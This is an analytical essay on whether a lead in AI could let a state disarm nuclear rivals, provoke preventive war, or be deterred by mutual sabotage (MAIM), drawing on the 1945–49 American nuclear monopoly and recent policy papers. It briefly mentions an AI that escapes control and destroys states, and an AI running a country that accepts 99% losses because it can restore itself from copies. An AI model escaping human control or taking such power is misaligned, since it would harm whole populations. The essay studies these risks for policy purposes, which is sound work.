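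Winter-Levy and Lalwani recognise that strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of a rival's arsenal. Most academic theorists hold that it changes little if the surviving weapons can still devastate a country. The US government has long preferred "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader that shares this view may not need a perfect strike. Its threats to escalate might also become more credible, provided that the rival thinks the leader holds this view.

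How much damage a government considers unacceptable is a political question, and the answer may change with circumstances. A government already losing a major war might accept risks it would never take in peacetime. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI in charge of a country might tolerate the destruction of 99% of its own side, because it could restore itself from copies and rebuild. Such an AI would need a much smaller advantage before attacking than a democracy would.

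### Who can move faster?

Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Suppose the leader needs B years to build a new system, the rival notices D years after work begins, and it then needs R years to field a countermeasure. The leader's window of advantage lasts

W = D + R − B

years, or does not open at all if W is negative. Suppose a constellation of interceptors takes four years to build. If the rival notices the launches after one year and needs two years to add decoys and new delivery systems, W is −1, and the countermeasures are ready a year too early for the leader. Now suppose that new software lets the leader find mobile launchers in images it already collects. The leader needs three months to install the software, the rival takes two years to find out, and hiding the launchers better takes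 six months. In that case the window is open for two years and three months. The numbers are invented, but they show why a secret improvement in analysis could be more dangerous than a huge construction project.

Pimpale estimates that a state could be ready to attack two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The Trump administration estimates that its planned Golden Dome missile defence will take three years, a figure *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. A rival cannot build many submarines in that time, but it can raise its alert level, dig tunnels, make decoys and put more warheads on its missiles. Pimpale agrees that tunnels and decoys are relatively quick to build, but expects the leader to use its better AI to counter each measure faster than the rival can devise the next.

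This advantage seems real in software but doubtful in hardware. A leader may design a better interceptor in a week but still has to replace the thousands already in orbit, while the rival may need only a different kind of decoy. The leader also has to meet all the requirements at once. If it learns to track submarines in 2033 but does not finish its missile defence until 2036, the rival has three years to make its submarines harder to find.

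Pimpale considers building the satellites and interceptors in secret and building them in the open. Secrecy leaves the rival less time to respond, but espionage could reveal the plan, and the leader gains nothing unless it attacks. If the leader builds openly, the rival may give in without a war, but it also has longer to prepare. The satellites and interceptors would be hard to hide, so a secret attempt would probably depend on disguising their purpose.

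### Wrestling matches and auctions

A leader that cannot disarm its rival might still hope to coerce it. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing the conventional fight can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as its military strength.

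North Korea is the best example of a nuclear-armed state that much stronger rivals have been unable to disarm. It has less than half of South Korea's population, and Winter-Levy put the combined economies of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. An AI lead that made the American economy ten times larger might make North Korea little easier to disarm.

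A simple model shows what a lead could change. Let V be what a government would lose by giving way and L what it would lose in a nuclear war. The highest risk of war that it should accept is

p = V ÷ L

Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the leader is fighting over something worth 5 to it, it should accept at most a 5% risk of that war. A rival fighting for its survival might value that at 60 and accept a risk of up to 60%, so the leader backs down. If AI reduces the leader's losses in a nuclear war from 100 to 20, the leader can accept a risk of up to 25%. It still loses a contest over the rival's survival, but it now wins one over an island worth 5 to it and 10 to the rival, because the rival accepts at most a 10% risk.

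Partly disarming a rival could therefore help the leader coerce it without making conquest possible. Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion about wars fought on other countries' territory. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the rest of the world.

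The leader might also make a series of small demands, each too minor to justify a nuclear threat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this possible but points out that it is very hard to know which demand will be one too many. A head of state may put up with a great deal and then react violently to a small insult. Better AI might not help the stronger side much, because being more rational is not always an advantage in this kind of bargaining. Geist told KBIA about an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which a negotiator visibly throws away his hearing aid so that the other side knows he can no longer hear its threats.

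### Where the two sides really differ

Neither Pimpale nor Fearon thinks that a state could reliably disarm Russia or China today, and both expect threatened states to respond. Pimpale also grants that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than defending against retaliation. They disagree partly because Pimpale asks whether a disarming strike could become technically feasible, while Fearon asks whether a government could be sure enough of success to order one. Both could be right, in which case a leader might be able to disarm its rival but never dare to try. The rival could not be certain of that restraint and might consider striking first.

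Pimpale and Fearon also disagree about what limits the leader. Pimpale assumes that engineering labour is the main cost of military hardware, so the side with better AI can keep reducing its costs. Fearon expects cheap decoys, randomness and secrecy to defeat even a much cleverer opponent. If satellites and interceptors become ten times cheaper for the leader but not for its rivals, Pimpale's case will be much stronger, though decoys could still cancel most of the gain.

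Someone who expects a fast intelligence explosion may think both of them too conservative, because the leader might invent ways of finding or disabling weapons that nobody has imagined. Winter-Levy accepts that this is possible. Fearon replies that if AI can have any power consistent with physics, no policy could protect against it. This is a fair point about policy, but it doesn't make unknown inventions less likely. A very fast takeoff would also leave rivals less time to respond, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that such a takeoff could change their conclusions.

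The answer also depends on the rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces, even though it has only about 600 warheads. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its weapons would give it time that it could not use well. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm because they have fewer weapons and fewer places to hide them.

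To become a singleton, however, the leader has to disarm every state that might retaliate, and at nearly the same time, since attacking one would warn the others. Pimpale notes that an attack on the United States could bring in Britain and France under the NATO treaty. If the leader had an independent 90% chance of disarming each of three countries, it would have only a 73% chance of disarming them all. A small nuclear state with no powerful ally could lose its deterrent long before anyone could dominate the world.

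## Would a state that is falling behind attack first?

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers fits a state that is losing an AI race. The leading state may offer generous terms today, but next year it will be stronger and will want better ones, and no court or police force can hold it to the old agreement. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that it can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other's strength and aims.

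### The promise a rising state cannot make

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, with control this year worth 0.1 and control in all later years together worth 0.9. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but only a 10% chance from next year on. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything for good.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect

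0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can do is let it have everything this year, which is worth 0.1. From next year the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could then get by fighting, which is 0.1 − 0.1, or nothing. The best possible peace is therefore worth

(0.1 × 1) + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.1

The declining state attacks even though both sides would do better with a permanent even split, which would give each 0.5, than with a war, from which each can expect only 0.4. The rising state might sincerely offer that split this year, but both sides know that it could take nearly everything next year.

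Neither state in this example is aggressive or misinformed. If the odds stayed at 50%, peace could be worth up to 0.46 to the declining state, so it would have no reason to fight. When the losses from war are this small, a fall to about 43% is enough to cause one. The speed of the fall matters too. If the declining state's chances fell by one percentage point a year, each year it would do better to wait than to attack, because concessions could make up for each small loss. This holds even though its chances would eventually reach the same 10%. This is one reason to fear a fast intelligence explosion more than a slow one.

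Patell and Guest describe two ways an AI lead would make promises even harder to believe. A penalty that would stop the leader from breaking its word today may look trivial once AI has made the leader far richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore act with restraint until it had the advantage, and then break its promise. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and those already there may grow more ambitious as domination becomes achievable. The problem is easier if the laggard expects to catch up in a few years, since the promise has to hold only for that long.

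### What nuclear retaliation changes

Now suppose both states have nuclear weapons, and war reduces each one's payoff by 0.6. For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1. Peace is still worth between 0 and 0.1, because the rising state can at worst leave it with nothing in later bargaining. Even giving up the whole stake at once, for a payoff of 0, would be better than fighting.

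With these numbers, war stops being worthwhile once the damage from fighting exceeds 0.4. Above that point, the declining state would prefer peace even if its future odds dropped to zero. The threat of nuclear retaliation can therefore prevent a war despite a huge shift in power.

But this assumes no outcome is worth less than zero to a state. A laggard that expected the leader to disarm it and then overthrow its government might count that as a loss of 0.5. Peace would then be worth 0.1 − (0.9 × 0.5), or −0.35, and a nuclear war, at −0.1, would look better. The laggard would make this calculation if it believed the leader was about to escape retaliation, whether or not the leader could.

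### The American nuclear monopoly

In the closest historical precedent, the state that was ahead had the motive to attack. Between August 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. In the terms of the example, the United States was the declining state, because it could attack without fear of atomic retaliation only until the Soviet Union had a bomb.

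The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures the Department of Energy later declassified. A team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one of these early bombs, and in 1948 the air force had only around 30 bombers that could carry them. President Truman did not receive a formal report on the size of the stockpile until April 1947, and the number shocked him.

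Truman's government first conditionally offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect all countries. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them before discussing controls. Each government was asking the other to trust it during the transition, so the Baruch Plan had its own commitment problem. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

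Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic programme of any country that was not a firm ally before that programme became a threat.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons and threaten war if it refused. In a private letter of May 1948, he accepted that Soviet troops might overrun western Europe in such a war but still thought it worth fighting. That November, newspapers reported a speech he gave at Westminster School as a call to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Russell protested that he had only set out the alternatives, and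 in the 1950s he denied that he had ever supported preventive war. In a 1959 BBC interview, he admitted that he had. He said he had expected the Russians to give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Scholars still disagree about whether he was advocating a war or only a threat.

John von Neumann seems to have had fewer reservations. After he died in 1957, Life magazine reported that he had said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark is second-hand, and by 1950 the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

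The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from challenging the United States. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, where more than two million people lived. Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Western allies supplied the sectors by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, though he had other reasons to avoid a war.

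Meanwhile Soviet scientists were working from a description of the American plutonium bomb that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence in 1945. They tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that they could have built a bomb without spies by 1951 or 1952, which would mean espionage shortened the American monopoly by two or three years.

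### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States did not have enough bombs to conquer the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many as the country had owned in 1948. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing rapidly into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. So even without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could threaten to retaliate by invading western Europe.

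American intelligence also misjudged how much time was left before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, but the first Soviet test came the following month. A government that expects to have four more years has little reason to start a war now. American planners also did not know where all the important Soviet atomic sites were, so even a successful attack might only have delayed the programme.

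Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong. NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war because it probably would not force a surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant. It is hard to tell how much these moral objections mattered, since the military case for attacking was also weak.

The American nuclear monopoly is a mildly reassuring precedent for AI. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. It expected to lose that monopoly, and serious people recommended war, but it did not attack. The Soviet Union, which was behind, did not attack either. It spied, built its own bomb and kept a large army in Europe. But this is a single case, and an AI race differs from it in some ways that would make an attack more likely and in others that would make one less likely.

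The most obvious difference from the atomic bomb is that AI might be able to design better AI, so a lead might grow while the laggard worked to catch up. Soviet scientists closed the American lead because they were solving a problem with a fixed answer. A state that expected to fall further behind would have much less reason to wait than Stalin did.

Everyone also knew after Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about AGI. Its arrival could also be much harder to detect. An American weather plane picked up fallout from the Soviet test within a week, but training a new AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air. Governments might miss the moment when an attack would have been useful, or wrongly believe that it had come.

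The most important difference from 1948 is probably that today's rivals all have nuclear weapons, which makes an open attack far more dangerous. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 to stop these countries from getting a bomb, and neither could retaliate with one. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. However, governments now have more ways to interfere without starting a war, including cyberattacks on the computers that train the models.

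### What would make an attack more likely?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied when AGI might tempt states to use force. They proposed four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, also describes the reasoning behind them):

| Variable | Attack looks better if | Attack looks worse if |
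|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | It will be large, fast and lasting | AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces |
| How well an attack would work | AI development depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and duplicated |
| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects to avoid escalation | It would probably lead to a general war |
| Whether conflict is coming anyway | The rival seems certain to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | The two sides could live with the new balance |

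The worked example covers the first and third variables. It omits the second because it assumes that a war settles the matter permanently. A raid on some data centres is much less decisive because the victim can rebuild. The fourth variable explains why a shift in power between friends rarely causes alarm, as in 1945, when Britain did not consider bombing American laboratories.

Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the study, has the same two findings. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and think that whoever gets it first will keep those advantages. If they also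 believe that they can stop the rival by force without starting a general war, they might risk an attack.

The leader would be more likely to attack first, even though it is winning, because a leader with a monopoly has something definite to lose, as the United States did with its nuclear monopoly in 1949. It also knows that the technology works, and it could use its AI to plan the attack, carry out the cyber part and look for a way to limit retaliation. The laggard has weaker tools and faces a stronger opponent. It also has to act earlier, on a forecast, because by the time it is certain, it may be too late.

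The leader has less need to fight, though. If its research is speeding up, it can pull further ahead without attacking. Its motive to attack is strongest when its progress has stalled, for example because a shortage of chips has halted a software explosion, and the laggard is catching up. A leader may also accept one rival having AGI if it sees AGI as an economic asset, but it will object strongly if it expects AGI to bring complete military dominance.

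A state that is behind could also steal the leader's models, use diplomacy to gain time, or work harder, as the Soviet Union did. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first. Theft looks more attractive than an attack in most circumstances, because it lets the state catch up with less risk of war. It would also reduce the leader's advantage without relying on the leader to keep any promise.

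### Beliefs and capabilities

Governments act on what they think AI can do, and they may be wrong. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how close it is or what it would actually do. A government that thought its rival was about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike could attack first, even though such a strike might be technically impossible. Rivals could also do nothing about a state that was on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, because they did not believe it would get there.

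A government may choose a war with poor odds if peace looks worse. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and the Japanese navy had enough for perhaps two years. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister that he could do well for the first six months or a year but had no confidence after that. Japan's leaders attacked anyway because they thought the alternative was to give up their conquests in China and decline. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI could plausibly feel the same way.

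Governments could misjudge the balance of power in several ways. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers, reacting to AlphaGo, tended to treat the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A state that is falling behind could make the same assumption about a company that its rival's government barely controls, and overestimate what that government can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

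The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries most about the period before AGI arrives, when states do not know how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because it would shorten this period and give everyone similar expectations. This would help if the main danger is that governments imagine threats that do not exist. But if the leader really is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, openness would let the lagging state see the threat clearly and know how long it had left to act.

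Clark describes a related dilemma for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power, they may get better safety policies, but they also give those leaders one of the motives for a preventive attack. Clark expects most people to say immediately that leaders should be told, but he does not think this settles the question. By the same reasoning, exaggerating the military value of AGI to win funding also makes war slightly more likely.

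*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the EA Forum, adds that leaders may understand very little during a rapid takeoff. New technologies would appear faster than anyone could work out their strategic implications, and leaders would have no similar situation to learn from. People could then make large mistakes through actions that seemed reasonable at the time. The essay also suggests that AI might cause disputes over things that states cannot divide, which is another of Fearon's explanations for war. The top position in a singleton would be one example, since two rivals cannot both hold it.

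### Reasons for doubt

Researchers who have studied how AI might start a war mostly expect that it will not. Burdette, Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak reach this conclusion in "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", a July 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Mueller explains in his chapter that AI would first have to make leaders more interested in using force, whether through insecurity, hatred, confusion or a feeling of invincibility. Deterrence would then have to fail, with leaders deciding that an attack is a good idea despite the risks. This second step usually does not happen, since wars between states are rare even though hostility is common. Mueller sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well for disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

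Rendall and colleagues see a danger of preventive war but give three reasons to doubt that a state falling behind would start one. The first is that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because it is still a theoretical possibility and they have no experience of it.

This protection is getting weaker. According to the same paper, President Trump declared in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. A few weeks earlier, the CNAS report had recommended a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that this could include attacks on Chinese data centres. The Chinese news site Guancha carried criticism that the idea was extremely reckless because it treated a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to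 hit civilian infrastructure. An exercise is not a plan of attack, and the report expresses doubt that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. Still, an analyst in Beijing could reasonably conclude that some Americans were thinking about a preventive strike, and ask what China should do about it.

The second reason is that an attacker may not know what to destroy. AI development depends on data centres, power stations, chip factories, software and people, and Mueller notes that an attacker could target any of them. The leader could move its work to other data centres and would probably have copies of its models. If the attacker is six months behind, a raid that delays the leader by six months only brings them level, and the leader may then rebuild faster.

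Suppose the laggard rates the harm from a loss at 10 and the harm from a war at 100, and a cyberattack has a 50% chance of preventing the loss. The expected gain is 5, so the laggard should accept at most a 5% risk of war. If the attack has only a 10% chance of working, the acceptable risk falls to 1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why uncertainty about the target discourages even attacks that require few resources.

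The third reason is fear of escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. To most people, a data centre looks much like an office building or warehouse. A president would have to explain to the public why stopping another country's computers from getting better at research was worth risking their lives.

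However, states have run such risks before. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy afterwards put the odds of war at "between one in three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Kennedy began with a naval blockade rather than an attack. The blockade raised the risk of war and left the next move to the Soviet Union. A state falling behind in an AI race might do something similar, such as issue an ultimatum and put its missiles on alert. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such risks if it could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

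Fearon also considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, because few leaders would think the gains worth the risks. He is more worried about an intense crisis or the start of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to strike. Belief in a new first-strike capability would increase that fear. In such a crisis, a government might attack even though it had never wanted a preventive war.

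Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a crisis. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues note that an AI race would make this existing dispute more dangerous. Mueller adds that if a war over Taiwan started for other reasons, either side might bomb the other's AI facilities during it. A war that stopped chip production there would do the most harm to the countries that relied on those chips most, so China would have less to lose than the United States if export controls had already cut off its supply.

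## What could deter attack while one side pulls ahead?

In an AI race, a government may want to deter both a rival's bid for dominance and an attack on its own AI programme. These aims conflict because data centres that are easy to sabotage make a bid for dominance risky but also expose every ordinary AI project to attack. Making them hard to sabotage discourages attacks, but it also leaves rivals unable to stop a leader that means to dominate. Proposals for keeping the peace differ mainly in whether they treat a bid for dominance or an attack as the greater danger.

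### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is mainly meant to deter the attempt to gain dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt at unilateral AI dominance. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten everyone else whether or not the rival kept control of it, since a state in control could subdue the others and an AI that escaped control might destroy them all. They conclude that no superpower would wait to see which of these happened.

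The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then secretly degrade a training run, launch open cyberattacks, bomb data centres and, at the top of the ladder, attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step would give the rival another chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) suggests further steps, such as hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, or detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that its electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics across the country.

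Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM partly as the existing situation. States can already spy on and disrupt each other's AI projects and have strong reasons to do so, which would make MAIM the default without governments having to agree to it. But the paper also recommends that governments maintain MAIM by telling rivals what would trigger each step of escalation, building data centres in remote places where an attack would kill few people, not hardening them too heavily, and letting one another check what they are doing.

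The comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state strikes before its rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the two regimes differ in structure and offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a better analogy. That analogy is closer but not very reassuring, because China could respond with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

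### Where is the line?

To deter a rival, a state has to tell it what line not to cross. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern this line. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The other four are that the deterring state is able to strike, that it is willing to, that the harm it threatens outweighs the rival's possible gain, and that the rival weighs the two when deciding what to do.

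Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a line could be drawn. A state that has just automated its research may be close to a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal, which leaves its rivals very little room for error. The line is also blurry, because AI takes over research gradually and a model built for ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too. A leader could use what strategists call salami slicing, going from automating 60% of its research to 70% and then 80% without taking any step that seemed worth a war.

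Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia does not know exactly what one of its drones would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never fired.

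The reply is right about precision, but vague threats work in these cases because everyone can recognise an extreme violation. Causing a blackout across half of the United States would plainly be an attack, so a rival can stay safe by stopping well short of that. AI research has no violation that is so easy to recognise. From outside, a fully automated laboratory might look just like one in which people still make the decisions, and companies have commercial reasons to move steadily towards full automation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all else fails, early sabotage can show the rival where the line is. But by then deterrence has already failed once, and the rival has to guess correctly why it was attacked.

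MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could watch both more easily. But this would also hold back a great deal of harmless AI, and a government would have to threaten another country over chips that might only ever be used for harmless work such as customer service.

### Can a rival see it crossed?

Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why this would be hard:

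- Chips, computing power and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that it had developed far more cheaply than its American competitors' models.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and governments can respond.
- Many laboratories work on frontier AI, some of them at several sites.
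- The spying itself could cause a crisis, since a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might miss a new model architecture and do nothing until too late. Better intelligence reduces both errors, but false alarms remain a problem if real bids are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a bid. An intelligence service detects 90% of real bids, but it also raises the alarm in 10% of the years when there is none. When it does raise the alarm, the chance that the bid is real is

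(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

About two alarms in three would be false, even though the service is good at its job. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads to more spying, but not if it leads to a missile strike.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI thinks this is circular, because a state can't threaten to punish a violation it would need inspections to see. Hendrycks and Khoja say states can begin with ordinary espionage and add verification later, including devices that confirm where chips are and AI systems that inspect data centres without revealing everything inside them. But Arnold points out that AI might already have passed the dangerous thresholds by the time these verification tools work.

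Poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, which is the more general defence of MAIM. Governments would fear hidden projects even if nobody had published a paper about sabotage. But a doctrine of acting on those suspicions makes the consequences of a mistake worse. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoia.

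One side would also see more of its rival's progress than the other. Arnold thinks Chinese spies can get into American laboratories, which have weak security, more easily than American spies can get into Chinese ones. China might therefore see an American bid coming while the United States missed a Chinese one. Outsiders can learn something from the many Chinese models that anyone can download, but nothing about what a company keeps private.

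### Would anyone believe the threat?

A leader might doubt that its rival would risk a war over something most people see as harmless. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the victim of sabotage could also threaten to retaliate. The US government's 2018 nuclear posture review said the country might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this same kind of threat as proof that vague deterrence works. If such a threat protects the American power grid, it probably protects American data centres too, and so deters the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

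Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defence. A Chinese government might well agree. But deterrence depends on whether the American government would expect China to act on that view, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little follow-through.

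Wildeford and Delaney add that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack, since AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because sabotage ruins a project whoever carries it out. That works if the only aim is to stop the project, but a state that wants to change its rival's behaviour has to let the rival know what it objects to. The quietest forms of sabotage are the least likely to start a war, but they are poor warnings because the rival might mistake a failed training run for a bug or blame the wrong country.

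Stealing the leader's model may be the exception. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argued that theft counts as a kind of maiming, because states fear the gap in capabilities and theft narrows it. Theft also carries less risk of war than an attack, though a laggard short of chips would gain less from it.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined leader. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. The Stuxnet worm, perhaps the most famous cyberattack on physical equipment, damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are spread among different operators and come in different types, and an operator who spots an attack can switch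 off the power. In war games the essay's author took part in, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects but neither ever halted the other's, though the author admits that the sample is small.

How much this matters depends on the prize. Let G be what a leader expects to gain from superintelligence, C the cost of the project, q the chance that sabotage stops it for good, e the chance that racing leads to a general war, and L the loss from that war. Racing is worthwhile for the leader if

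(1 − q) × G > C + e × L

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the project costs 1. With no risk of war, sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make racing a bad bet. If racing also carries a 5% risk of a war that would do 100 in damage, the expected prize must exceed 6 instead of 1, so sabotage needs to succeed only more than 40% of the time. Most of the deterrence then comes from the fear of war, not from the sabotage. MIRI makes the same point by distinguishing denial, which makes an action fail, from punishment, which makes the state regret the action even if it succeeds. If sabotage only delays the leader, MAIM has to rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

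Algorithmic progress helps the leader recover from an attack, because bombing a data centre doesn't destroy the methods its owners have discovered. If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips, the remaining tenth could train an equally good model after about two years, given the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated. If AI had already made research ten times as fast, this would take about two and a half months. The actual delay would be longer, because the attack would also destroy chips that researchers need for experiments.

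Dispersed computing also makes sabotage harder. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training across many sites or put it underground. Mazarr thinks neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily bury them. The supply chains for the best chips are also fragile, and a leader that stopped to protect everything would lose time.

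Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the hardware is vulnerable for now. An intelligence explosion would also need an enormous number of chips to run its AI researchers, so an attack could slow one down even if it could not undo what the researchers had already found. But sabotage works best while AI depends on a few huge sites, and a rival's motive to attack will be strongest later, when better methods may have made those sites less important. Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections and agreements to keep the hardware vulnerable, but the leader would have to accept them just as it became able to escape that vulnerability.

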